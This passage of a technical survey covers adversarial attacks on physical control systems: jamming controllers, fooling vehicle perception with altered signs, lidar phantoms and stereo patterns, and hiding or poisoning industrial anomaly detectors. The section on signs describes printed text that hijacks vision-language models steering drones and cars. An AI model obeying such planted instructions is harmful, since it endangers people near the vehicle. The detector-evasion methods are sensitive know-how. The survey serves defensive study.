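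Blocking a command can be as harmful as changing it. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, the study of jamming mentioned earlier, assumes that an actuator repeats its last command until a new one arrives, so a correct command can become harmful when the next one is blocked. With the same plant and controller, if the deviation is 1, the controller sends −0.6, which reduces the deviation to 0.5. The next command should be −0.3, but the attacker blocks it and the actuator applies −0.6 again. The table shows what happens if the attacker blocks four commands, either in a row or with one getting through in the middle.

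| Blocked commands | Deviation at successive steps |
|---|---|
| Four in a row | 0.50, −0.05, −0.66, −1.32, −2.05 |
| Two, then two more after a gap | 0.50, −0.05, −0.66, −0.33, 0.03, 0.43 |

Blocking all four in a row leaves the plant on the other side of its target, twice as far away as it was at first. A single delivered command undoes much of the damage. The effect also depends on when the attack starts. If the plant had been at its target with a command of zero, repeating that command would have done nothing.

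The study proves a related result for a linear approximation of the plant. For a given number of blocked steps, the upper bound on the plant's deviation is highest when the steps are consecutive. Another schedule may still cause a larger actual deviation, because the bound accounts for the size of deviations but not their direction.

The trained attacker chose at each decision whether to let a command through or jam the channel for up to eight steps. It gained reward for moving the plant away from its target and for crashing it, and lost reward for jamming. The team had to reduce the bonus for a crash from 1,000 points to 100 because, with the larger bonus, the learning algorithm could not distinguish a short attack from a long one when both ended in a crash.

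The table shows the average jamming time in seconds, only for episodes that ended in a crash. LQR is the conventional linear controller described earlier. The learned controller is the one trained most strongly to send few commands.

| Plant and controller | Regular bursts | Greedy attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Pole on a cart, LQR | No crashes | 0.89 | 0.88 |
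| Pole on a cart, learned | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Drone, LQR | 1.99 | 2.07 | 0.76 |

Planning saved almost no jamming time against an LQR that balances a pendulum or pole, because the best approach was to block everything from the start, which the greedy attacker also did. The trained attacker's advantage there was the reliability described earlier. It had more to plan for against the drone, because tilting too far, drifting sideways and changing height each counted as a crash.

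Timing also helps an attacker against the learned controller for the pole. In one episode, the trained attacker waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted between commands, then jammed the channel in a single burst. The pole passed its 12-degree limit after 0.56 seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds under the greedy attacker, which jammed continuously. A controller that sends few commands saves communication but leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit.

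The attacker did not need complete or accurate measurements of the drone. The team retrained the attacker against one of the drone's learned controllers, first with noisy observations and then without speed information. It still crashed the drone in every episode, with average jamming times between 0.47 and 0.68 seconds. All of this took place in simulation, and the attacker trained against the same controller it later attacked.

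### Other participants who mislead the policy

*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by the part of the learning process that the attacker changes: the state, the action, the model or the reward. An attacker can change the state without tampering with data by acting in the same environment as the controller. For example, a driver can brake in front of an automated car, or a large electricity customer can switch equipment on and off to provoke a response from a grid controller.

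If o is the attacker's own action, the next state depends on what both sides do:

T̂(s, o, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s)·T(s, a, o, s′)

The policy now receives the true state s. As long as the policy stays fixed, the attacker again faces a Markov decision process and can train by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 example from Gleave and colleagues, in which an attacker learned actions that changed the environment and thereby changed what the other policy observed.

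This attacker is limited by what their own vehicle or equipment can do and what other people will tolerate, not by the set B(s). Comparing sensors does not help the defender, because they all report the same true events. An operator would have to recognise the behaviour itself as hostile, and a single instance of it may look ordinary.

### Lost reward and violated safety limits

Most of the experiments with false readings and commands report how much reward the policy lost. Reward measures what the designers chose to optimise, which may be a poor measure of danger. Suppose a tank should hold 2.0 metres of water and overflows at 3.0, and that at each step the policy loses reward equal to the squared deviation from the target. The first attack in the table keeps the level 0.3 metres too low for 100 steps. The second lets it rise over five steps to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 metres above the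 target.

| Attack | Lost reward | Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0.3 metres too low for 100 steps | 9.0 | No |
| Level rises to 3.1 metres in five steps | 2.4 | Yes |

An attacker who minimises reward would choose the first attack, and a tester who ranks attacks by lost reward would consider it nearly four times as serious. To find the dangerous one, the tester has to change the attacker's objective. Let Pₖ(s) be the highest probability with which the attacker can force the plant into an unsafe state within k steps. It equals 1 if s is already unsafe. For any other state, P₀(s) is 0 and

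Pₖ(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ)·Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′)·Pₖ₋₁(s′)

This has the same form as the equation for the lowest return, so the same methods can solve it.

The choice of objective has made a difference in practice. Shi and colleagues' attacker toppled walking robots only when they rewarded it for falls. In the simulated driving task from the previous section, the attack barely lowered the reward but greatly raised the safety cost. The hovering spacecraft, by contrast, lost reward by burning fuel but did not crash. Ant's score of −872 means that the robot moved in the wrong direction, but does not show how often it fell.

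Sometimes the two measures coincide. In a standard pendulum task, the policy earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. The strongest attack in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper reduced the average score from 1,000 to 92, so the pole fell after about 92 steps on average. The jamming study avoids the problem by counting crashes directly. Its figures still need to be compared with a baseline without an attack, because one of its learned controllers let the pole fall in 31 per cent of episodes without jamming.

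A controller for a power grid, a building or a process plant can easily become unsafe with little loss of reward. A policy that heats a building may earn reward for saving energy and keeping rooms comfortable, but one frozen pipe in a winter barely affects its average reward. In a grid, a brief swing in frequency may hardly change the average cost of electricity, yet be large enough for protective equipment to disconnect generators. A test of such a controller should therefore report the lost reward and also how often, for how long and by how much the attack violates each physical limit.

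The speed of the physical process also affects whether an operator can intervene. The drone crashed after less than a second of jamming, while many industrial processes change over minutes or hours. If the attacker blocks the command to stop a pump that raises the water level by one centimetre a minute, a tank with one metre of free space overflows after 100 minutes. In that time, the operator can notice the rising level and close a valve by hand, unless the attacker also falsifies the level shown on the operator's screen.

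## Misleading vehicles and drones through what their sensors see

Most attackers in the previous section could rewrite a controller's readings or commands. Someone standing at the roadside can only change what the sensors observe. A conventional self-driving system processes those observations in several stages, and an attack changes how the vehicle moves only if the resulting error carries through all of them. Perception turns camera images and laser returns into a list of objects. Tracking follows each object from frame to frame, and prediction estimates where it will go next. Planning then chooses a path and speed, which the controller converts into steering and braking.

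*SoK*, the survey of sensor weaknesses, traces this path for published attacks on cars, ground robots and drones. For each error, it notes how precisely the attacker can control it, how many frames it appears in and how close to the vehicle it takes effect. These properties determine whether the next stage filters out the error or amplifies it.

### Why a car can stop at a sign that its detector misses

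Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that an altered stop sign could mislead a neural network. Later studies of such signs mostly counted the camera frames in which a detector missed the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether a car would also fail to stop in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

Researchers printed altered signs from earlier research and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, to measure how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then used a driving simulator that dropped the same share of detections at random while ordinary tracking, planning and control programs drove the car. The most effective sign had an average success rate of 71 per cent against its detector. Yet the car never passed the stop line with any of the signs, in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

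The main reason was tracking. A tracker keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it in R frames in a row. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the probability that it misses all of the next R frames is

pᴿ

With R = 6, this is about 5 per cent for p = 0.6 and 89 per cent for p = 0.98. A sign can therefore stay on the list even if the detector misses it most of the time.

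The misses also have to come early enough. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v²/(2a)

to stop. At 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10, 15 and 20 metres for the three speeds. One detector still found its altered sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so a car at 30 miles per hour knew about the sign before it had to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how the sign's size in the image changes as the car approaches. In a simple camera model, a sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records many more small images of the sign than large ones. Earlier attacks treated all sizes in a chosen range as equally likely. The redesigned attacks weighted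 sizes by 1/s² and ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop. The table shows how often the car passed the stop line under one attack on the YOLO v5 detector.

| Speed (miles per hour) | Stopping distance | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 30 | 15 m | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 20 m | 0% | 100% |

The attack worked best when the sign was far away and looked small, which is when a faster car has to recognise it. At 25 miles per hour, even the 10 per cent required an extra adjustment to the pattern.

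The original attack failed completely in the first experiment partly because the car could brake hard. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at 35 miles per hour grew to 36 metres, and the attack caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker and 50 per cent with another.

The results for stop signs also do not apply to every object. A patterned T-shirt designed in earlier research to hide a pedestrian from the detector caused collisions in 47 per cent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version caused them in 82 per cent.

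### Lane markings and phantom vehicles

Automated lane centring relies on the road markings in every control cycle, so an error in the estimated lane moves the car sideways for as long as the error lasts. Sato and colleagues exploited this in 2021 by placing patterned patches on the road surface. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that the patches could make a car leave its lane before the driver could react. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second with 0.9 metres to spare would cross the line in 1.8 seconds.

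Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker who sends false pulses can make an obstacle appear where there is none. *SoK* describes two ways a phantom vehicle could make a car brake hard. The direct way is to place it immediately in front of the car, but creating objects closer than about 5 metres remains difficult against modern lidar sensors and robust detectors.

The other way starts with a phantom at medium range that appears to move. Suppose it seems to be 40 metres ahead in the next lane, drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. The tracker treats it as a vehicle, and the prediction stage calculates that it will be in the car's lane in about three seconds. The planner may then brake to avoid the predicted collision, although nothing has appeared directly ahead. The attacker has to keep the phantom moving consistently over many frames, which is achievable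 with existing methods, according to the survey.

Tracking protects the car against a hidden stop sign by retaining the sign through frames in which the detector misses it. It also helps an attacker create a phantom vehicle, since an intermittent false signal becomes a continuous false object. If a designer makes the tracker drop undetected objects sooner, phantom vehicles become harder to sustain, but stop signs become easier to hide.

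The graphs in *SoK* express expert judgement about conventional designs with separate stages. They leave out end-to-end networks, which may have no separate tracker to filter errors. *AD²* (2026) attacks such networks in closed loop without access to their internals, and notes that few researchers have studied their robustness under these conditions. Separate stages do not guarantee protection either. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which small perception errors led to disproportionately large control failures, so a detector's accuracy alone is a poor guide to safety.

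### Stripes that change an obstacle's distance

Some vehicles, drones and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. If the lenses are a distance B apart and an object shifts by d pixels, its distance is

Z = f·B/d

where f is again the focal length, in pixels. To find d, a program takes a small region of the left image and looks for the best match in the right one. Evenly spaced stripes make several places match almost equally well.

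Suppose f·B is 80 and a striped surface stands 10 metres away, so the correct shift is 8 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 3 pixels, shifts of 5 and 11 pixels also match, giving distances of 16 and 7.3 metres. The error is larger when the surface appears too far away because distance is inversely proportional to the shift.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can control the distance a stereo camera system reports. They trace the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can influence the matching. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, their patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away, which can delay necessary braking, or up to 12 metres closer, which can trigger needless braking.

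In a driving test with real equipment, a half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Bhupathiraju and colleagues also showed in the CARLA driving simulator that the attack was feasible at up to 40 kilometres per hour, a speed at which a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second.

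The attack does not require adversarial machine learning. It worked on two conventional matching algorithms, which compare patches of pixels by a fixed formula, and the three learned depth models in the study had a similar vulnerability. Replacing the learned model with a conventional one would therefore not remove the weakness. The pattern does not have to cover the whole scene. A fence or another row of regularly spaced objects can also cause the same error by accident, according to the University of Florida.

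Earlier attacks on stereo vision used other methods. *DoubleStar* (2021) shone two lights at a stereo camera so that each looked brighter to a different lens. The matching program matched the two lights as one object and reported a false obstacle nearby. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures that fooled depth models in digital images worked poorly as printed patches. Adding regular gaps to form stripes made the patches much more effective, including against a commercial Intel RealSense camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) designed patterns that make an object blend into the depth of its surroundings.

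A planner could respond more cautiously if it knew that two distances were equally plausible. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that perception, planning and control rarely pass such uncertainty to one another, so systems often act decisively on doubtful information. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not work, and they propose using the similarity scores of the candidate matches to detect and suppress false depths.

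### Choosing which component to mislead

In the state-machine model by Choi and colleagues, described in the first section, an attacker plans a sequence of driving states for a car. Different states expose different components, such as the lane detector on the motorway and the kerb detector during parking.

Suppose a car is keeping its lane and an attacker wants it to stop. Misleading its camera with a fake obstacle is easier and less risky than imitating the radio signal of an emergency vehicle, but even if the car is fooled, the result depends on how it responds to obstacles. If it is tuned for caution, it slows down, which brings it one state closer to stopping. If it is tuned to keep traffic flowing, it changes lane, passes the obstacle and returns to lane keeping, the state in which it started.

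Suppose, for example, that the attacker can create a convincing obstacle in one lane 90 per cent of the time. The cautious car slows down for 9 obstacles in 10, and the other car for only 1 in 10.

| Attack | Probability that the cautious car slows down | Probability that the overtaking car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Fake obstacle in one lane | 81% | 9% |
| Fake obstacles in both lanes | At least 81% | 81% |

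The second row assumes that the two fakes succeed independently, each with probability 0.9, so both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It also assumes that a car with both lanes blocked always slows down. Against the overtaking car, the harder attack is nine times as likely to work, because the car can't drive round. A tester who measured only how often the camera reported an obstacle would prefer the easier attack.

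Without a deadline, the attacker's best action in each state stays the same over time. If the attacker must succeed within a fixed number of steps, the best action also depends on how many steps remain. For example, a route through parking that takes the car two steps is useless when only one remains.

The model is a work in progress, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on a vehicle. A real attacker might see the current camera image before choosing what to do, and the attack would then be more or less likely to succeed than the average for that state. Designers might also use the model to change the state machine itself so that no easily forced sequence of states leads to a dangerous one, but Choi and colleagues leave that to future work.

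### Signs that a controller takes as instructions

Some experimental vehicles and drones use vision-language models, which process images together with text, to decide what to do. The model receives camera images and a question, such as which rooftop is safe to land on, and its written answer becomes a command for a conventional controller. Because the model can read, words in the scene can influence its answer.

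Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied an attacker who can place a sign in the camera's view but cannot touch the vehicle or enter its computers. The attacker knows the task and the operator's instructions to the model, and can send it queries beforehand. The weights remain secret. The attack looks for a sign π that works on as many images I₁, …, Iₙ as possible:

maximise Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ]

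Here p is the operator's question, g adds the sign to an image, f is the model's answer and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. Another language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which had worked. An automatic search then chose among these phrases and adjusted the colours.

The team tested three tasks. A drone had to choose between an empty and a crowded rooftop for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system that receives six camera images, had to choose the car's next action. CloudTrack, which searches for objects from a drone, had to find a police car. The paper's introduction gives attack success rates of up to 68.1 per cent for landing, 81.8 for driving and 95.5 for tracking, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* repeats them. The detailed results in the current version of the paper differ from these figures for landing and tracking.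 The table shows the percentage of the time that two models gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Task | Model | New images, no attack | Images used to design the sign | New images with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 8B | 21.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
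| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 8B | 15.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 |

The signs worked almost as well on new images as on the original ones with GPT-4o, but less well with InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being better at reading. In the driving task, InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the new images even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points.

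The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. For tracking with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 87 per cent of the time, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours never succeeded. Landing was harder to attack, with a success rate of 26 per cent for good words alone and 73 per cent when the colours were adjusted as well. A sign designed for a single image did better than the general sign on that image but worse on new ones, at 48 per cent compared with 71.

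Ordinary adversarial patches, which contain no words, were less effective than signs in the landing task. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the image fooled LLaVA, a vision-language model, in 10 per cent of cases, and one covering 64 per cent fooled it in 40 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the team tested the signs on a different model. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples from the driving task, so a bystander might not understand an instruction that the model follows.

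A wrong answer to one image may not make a vehicle move dangerously, so Burbano and colleagues ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone kept receiving new images as it approached. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the roof strewn with debris in 92 per cent of runs when there was one. However, the team replayed the same flight path each time.

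They also printed the signs for a small robotic car. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often the model output a command to proceed.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4% | 17% |
| On the robot in front | 88% | 54% |
| Beside the route | 93% | 42% |

The team varied the lighting and the positions of the sign and the other robot. For the baseline, they removed the objects that carried the signs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of having an extra object in view. GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the words mattered. One included a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, followed by the conclusion, based on the sign, that moving forward was safe. This fits Ma and colleagues' argument that a plan can make sense in language and still be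 unsafe in the physical world.

Both models were general-purpose products not trained specifically for driving, and both are old by late 2026 standards. The attacks' success rates are therefore weak evidence of how the newest models, or a system trained to distrust signs, would respond. The image tests used little more than a hundred pictures, and the robot tests took place indoors at small scale. The study did not test any of the defences it proposes.

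Vehicles have to obey real signs, so ignoring all text would be a poor defence. Burbano and colleagues mention road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs, which already confuse some autonomous cars. Accepting instructions only from known people can work in a home but not on a public street. A vehicle would instead have to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation, for example by refusing to follow a sign to proceed when another vehicle blocks the way.

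### Objects that disrupt robot models

Vision-language-action models turn images and a spoken or written task directly into a robot's movements, so there may be no written command for a safety program to check before the robot moves. Attacks on these models have mostly used textures and patches that make the robot fail at its task.

In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed patches to place within the camera's view. A vision-language-action model first converts the image and the instruction into lists of numbers that represent their content. The team designed the patches to make the numbers for the altered image differ as much as possible from those for the clean one, and no longer correspond to those for the instruction. The attacker doesn't need to know which movements the robot can make or how the rest of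 the model works. The patches greatly increased failures in a standard simulated benchmark, and the team's defence effectively reduced the damage.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a textured sphere instead of a flat patch. They designed the same sphere to disrupt the planned path, the steps of the task and the individual movements. It reduced the average success rates of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent, and in complex scenes success fell almost to zero. They tested it in simulation and with real robots.

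The falls in success rate don't show how often these attacks could injure someone, because a robot that fails to pick up a cup has done less harm than one that moves where an attacker wants. Lost reward was a similarly poor measure of danger in the previous section. All these attacks leave the model unchanged, unlike a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training.

### What a second sensor adds

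A common defense against attacks on perception is sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor. Stripes that confuse a stereo camera should not affect radar, which measures distance with radio waves. An attacker then has to fool both sensors or produce an error large enough to dominate the combined estimate. *SoK* treats this as an explicit condition that an attack must meet to go any further.

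The protection this gives depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 60 per cent of the time and the radar 10 per cent, independently of each other. The last row of the table adds a third sensor that the attacker can fool 10 per cent of the time.

| The system accepts an obstacle if | Attacker hides a real obstacle | Attacker creates a false obstacle |
|---|---|---|
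| Either of two sensors reports it | 6% | 64% |
| Both of two sensors report it | 64% | 6% |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 12% | 12% |

With two sensors, each rule protects well against one attack but makes the other slightly easier than it would be with the camera alone. Three sensors help against both attacks, as long as the attacker can't fool two of them with the same trick.

Distance estimates raise a similar problem. Suppose an obstacle is 30 metres away, and the radar measures this correctly but the attacked camera gives 50 metres. A system that gives the camera 80 per cent of the weight estimates 46 metres, and one that gives it 20 per cent estimates 34. Comparing the two readings shows that they differ by 20 metres, but not which one is wrong. The system needs an estimate of how reliable each sensor is under the present conditions, or it has to slow down until the readings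 agree.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and Wu (2026) measured the robustness of five algorithms that combine camera and radar data to detect objects or estimate depth. Robustness clearly differed depending on which sensor was attacked, so an attacker gains by choosing the right one. They conclude that fusion does not by itself guarantee robustness. They recommend, among other measures, estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking for consistency, and switching to a controlled fallback when a sensor deteriorates badly.

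Combining stereo images with lidar has not solved the problem either. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked one such model, and the University of Florida reports the same underlying vulnerability across the sensors, algorithms and models the team tested. Choi and colleagues also cite earlier attacks that misled perception or a vehicle's estimate of its position despite the use of several sensors.

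Some components that look redundant cannot check each other. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a test that put a scratched glass cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera and a clean one over the other. The camera then reported a dense false surface much closer than the real scene. The clean lens could not correct the error because a stereo camera needs both images to calculate a single distance. By contrast, radar and a stereo camera each measure distance independently, so a program can at least compare their results.

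Sensor fusion helps least against the written signs in *CHAI*. A camera, a lidar and a radar can all correctly detect a flat board beside the road, so their readings don't conflict. The mistake arises when the model treats the words as an instruction. To prevent it, a check would have to compare the resulting command with the physical situation, such as a measured obstacle in the vehicle's path.

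## Staying hidden from the anomaly detector in an industrial plant

An anomaly detector in an industrial plant compares readings from multiple sensors, often dozens at a time. Pipes connect the plant's tanks and pumps, so an intruder who disturbs one part of the process usually changes readings elsewhere. The detector uses these connections to detect the disturbance. If the intruder can falsify some of the readings before they reach the detector, they may be able to hide the disturbance. Their chances depend on which readings they control and what the detector has learned about the plant.

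### How a detector learns what is normal

Recordings of attacks are rare because collecting them could damage the plant, so engineers usually train detectors on normal operation alone. A prediction-based detector estimates each reading from earlier ones. A reconstruction-based detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that receives the plant's readings and tries to output the same numbers. The readings usually pass through a layer with fewer units than there are inputs, so the network cannot copy them and has to rely on regularities, such as the link between a pump's status and the flow in the pipe behind it. After training, the network reproduces normal readings closely but makes larger errors on unfamiliar combinations.

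With n readings yᵢ and outputs ŷᵢ, a common score is the average squared residual:

ε = (1/n)·Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

The detector raises an alarm if ε exceeds a threshold, for example the value that 99.5 per cent of the training data stay below. At one reading per second, the other 0.5 per cent would still cause about 430 false alarms a day, so detectors combine several time steps. Some average the score over a window. Others raise an alarm only if every residual in the window is too large, in which case one normal-looking set of readings per window keeps them silent. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up residuals over time:

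C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

Here b is the residual the designer tolerates at each step, and the detector raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Even small residuals trigger the alarm if they stay above b for long enough.

### Two linked sensors

Suppose a detector has learned that two sensor readings satisfy y₂ = 2·y₁, and it raises an alarm when the residual |y₂ − 2·y₁| exceeds 0.2. The true values are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2. An attacker who can falsify only y₁ can report at most 1.1, which brings the residual to 0.2. If the attacker can falsify both readings, they can report 0.5 and 1, and the residual stays at zero.

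CUSUM further restricts an attacker who controls one sensor. With b = 0.05 and h = 0.5, a constant residual of 0.18 never crosses the plain threshold, but it raises C by 0.13 per step and triggers an alarm at the fourth step. To stay hidden indefinitely, the attacker has to keep the residual at or below 0.05, which permits a shift of only 0.025. CUSUM does nothing against an attacker who controls both sensors, because there is no residual to add up. A third sensor would help if it measured something related to what the other two measure and the attacker could not reach it.

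Falsifying too few readings can also make an attack easier to detect. Suppose the attacker has doubled both true values, to 2 and 4. This detector would not flag the change, because the values still fit its rule. If the attacker then hides the change in y₁ by reporting 1, the residual rises to 2.

### Concealment with a few sensors out of many

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) measured how many sensors an attacker needs in more realistic systems. One dataset, BATADAL, contained 43 signals from a simulated water network. The other contained 82 signals, recorded every second, from WADI, a physical water distribution testbed in Singapore. Both included periods when someone had manipulated the process. The researchers trained an autoencoder-based detector on normal data, then altered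 the readings from those periods to hide the manipulation from it.

A white-box attacker can run the detector privately. The attacker finds the reading with the largest residual, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the best one and moves on to the next reading. The search stops when the total score falls below the threshold or the attacker runs out of attempts.

The black-box attacker does not know the detector's parameters or threshold and sends it no test queries because these could raise an alarm. Instead, the attacker records normal traffic and trains an autoencoder on it. During the attack, they pass the abnormal readings through the autoencoder and forward the output, which looks more like normal operation. A final step corrects impossible combinations, such as a pump that is off but has a speed above zero. On WADI, the autoencoder took about 5 milliseconds per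 set of readings, compared with 0.6 seconds for the white-box search.

Erba and colleagues compared these attackers with one who replays old recordings. The table shows the detector's recall on WADI, which is the share of time steps it flagged during the manipulations. Recall was 0.68 without concealment.

| Signals altered, out of 82 | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
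| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Replay worked well only when the attacker replaced nearly every signal. Replaying 30 signals made detection more likely than replaying none, because the old readings contradicted the current ones, as in the two-sensor example. The white-box attacker avoided such contradictions and needed to change only four signals to reduce the detector's recall to 0.12.

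The figures for small numbers of signals are a best case for the attacker, because for each manipulation the team chose the signals that their attacks had altered most often when the number was unlimited. An intruder who breaks into one programmable logic controller, the small computer that runs part of a plant, can alter only the signals from the sensors it serves. Under that limit, recall on WADI fell to 0.12 for the white-box attacker and 0.36 for the black-box one. When the black-box attacker could also read only those signals, recall fell only to 0.45.

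Even with a recall of 0.12, the detector flagged about one in eight of the time steps under attack, and a single alarm may be enough for an operator to investigate. The live trial on the WADI testbed is stronger evidence that attacks can go unnoticed. The detector caught four of five manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were, whichever attacker altered the readings. In that trial, however, the attacker could alter every signal.

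The black-box attack also worked on detectors built from other kinds of neural network. On BATADAL, altering all signals reduced the recall of one from 0.63 to 0.12 and of another from 0.67 to 0.18. Training the attacker's network on similar data from the same plant was enough, without making it imitate any of these detectors. When it was trained on a random 5 per cent of the year's simulated recordings, equivalent to about 18 days, the attack reduced the autoencoder-based detector's average recall to 0.22.

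### Constant readings that pass as normal

Some detectors can be fooled with much less effort. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four detectors that other researchers had published at leading security conferences. None used a deep neural network or equations for the plant's physics. The attacker replaced the readings with each sensor's long-term average, random values around that average, or an old recording.

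| What the detector checks | No concealment | Constant average | Random values | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one sensor over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules that link sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prediction of one sensor, with CUSUM | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Three sensors now and 100 steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers are again recall. A constant reading defeated three of the four detectors, although a person would probably notice the flat line on a chart. The detector with CUSUM predicts each reading from the previous 20. If those all equal the average, it predicts roughly the average again, so the residual almost disappears and C falls to zero. The rule-based detector mostly checks what should happen after an event, such as a valve opening, and when every reading is frozen, there are no events to trigger those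 checks.

The rule-based detector caught attacks that used random values because these included implausible pump and valve states. The researchers then fed the detector states that never occur in normal operation, such as a fraction between on and off, or held the states constant. Recall fell to 0.05 because no rule covered previously unseen states. Halving the spread of the random values brought the CUSUM detector's recall close to zero.

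The remaining detector is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between normal and abnormal combinations of readings. Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it with parts removed to find out why it was robust. Without the later readings, it failed against constant values. With only one sensor, it failed against all the attacks. It stayed robust when trained on normal data alone, so its robustness came from comparing several sensors over time rather than from training on examples of attacks. Replaying the readings of all three sensors still defeated it completely, but replaying those of two reduced its recall only to 0.77.

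These tests are better evidence of how constant readings can go undetected than of how often they would in a working plant. The researchers tested each single-sensor detector on only one sensor. They also had to rebuild two detectors whose code was not public, and for the rule-based one they could not reproduce the published results on two other datasets.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

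A plant changes as pumps wear and operators adjust the process, so a detector trained on old data may raise more and more false alarms. Operators can retrain it regularly on recent data that caused no alarm. An attacker who controls a sensor can use this retraining to shift what the detector classifies as normal.

In the two-sensor example, the attacker first reports y₁ = 1.1 while the true values remain 1 and 2. This causes no alarm, so the false reading enters the training data, and the detector might learn y₂ = 1.9·y₁ as a compromise. It then accepts a y₁ of up to about 1.16, because |2 − 1.9 × 1.16| is about 0.2. Repeating this can lower the slope further, but below 1.8 the true readings of 1 and 2 would cause an alarm. This detector has only one slope to adjust. A neural network can learn to accept an extra pattern while still accepting the normal ones, so the attacker can change what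 it accepts further without causing alarms on normal readings.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, demonstrated this on autoencoders. They turned to poisoning because earlier research had found it hard to cause serious physical damage undetected with only some of the sensors. Their attacker prepares a set P of false recordings so that a planned attack A will later go unnoticed:

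minimise L(A, w*) over P, where w* minimises the training loss on D and P together

D is the clean training data, w* is the set of weights after retraining, and L is the detector's error on the planned attack. Neither P nor normal operation is allowed to cause an alarm.

The team tried two ways of choosing P. In the simpler one, the attacker starts with a normal recording and changes it partway towards the planned attack. If the altered recording would cause an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step; otherwise they wait for the detector to retrain and continue from there. The other method runs the training backwards to calculate how each false recording affects the final weights, then follows the gradient. The researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

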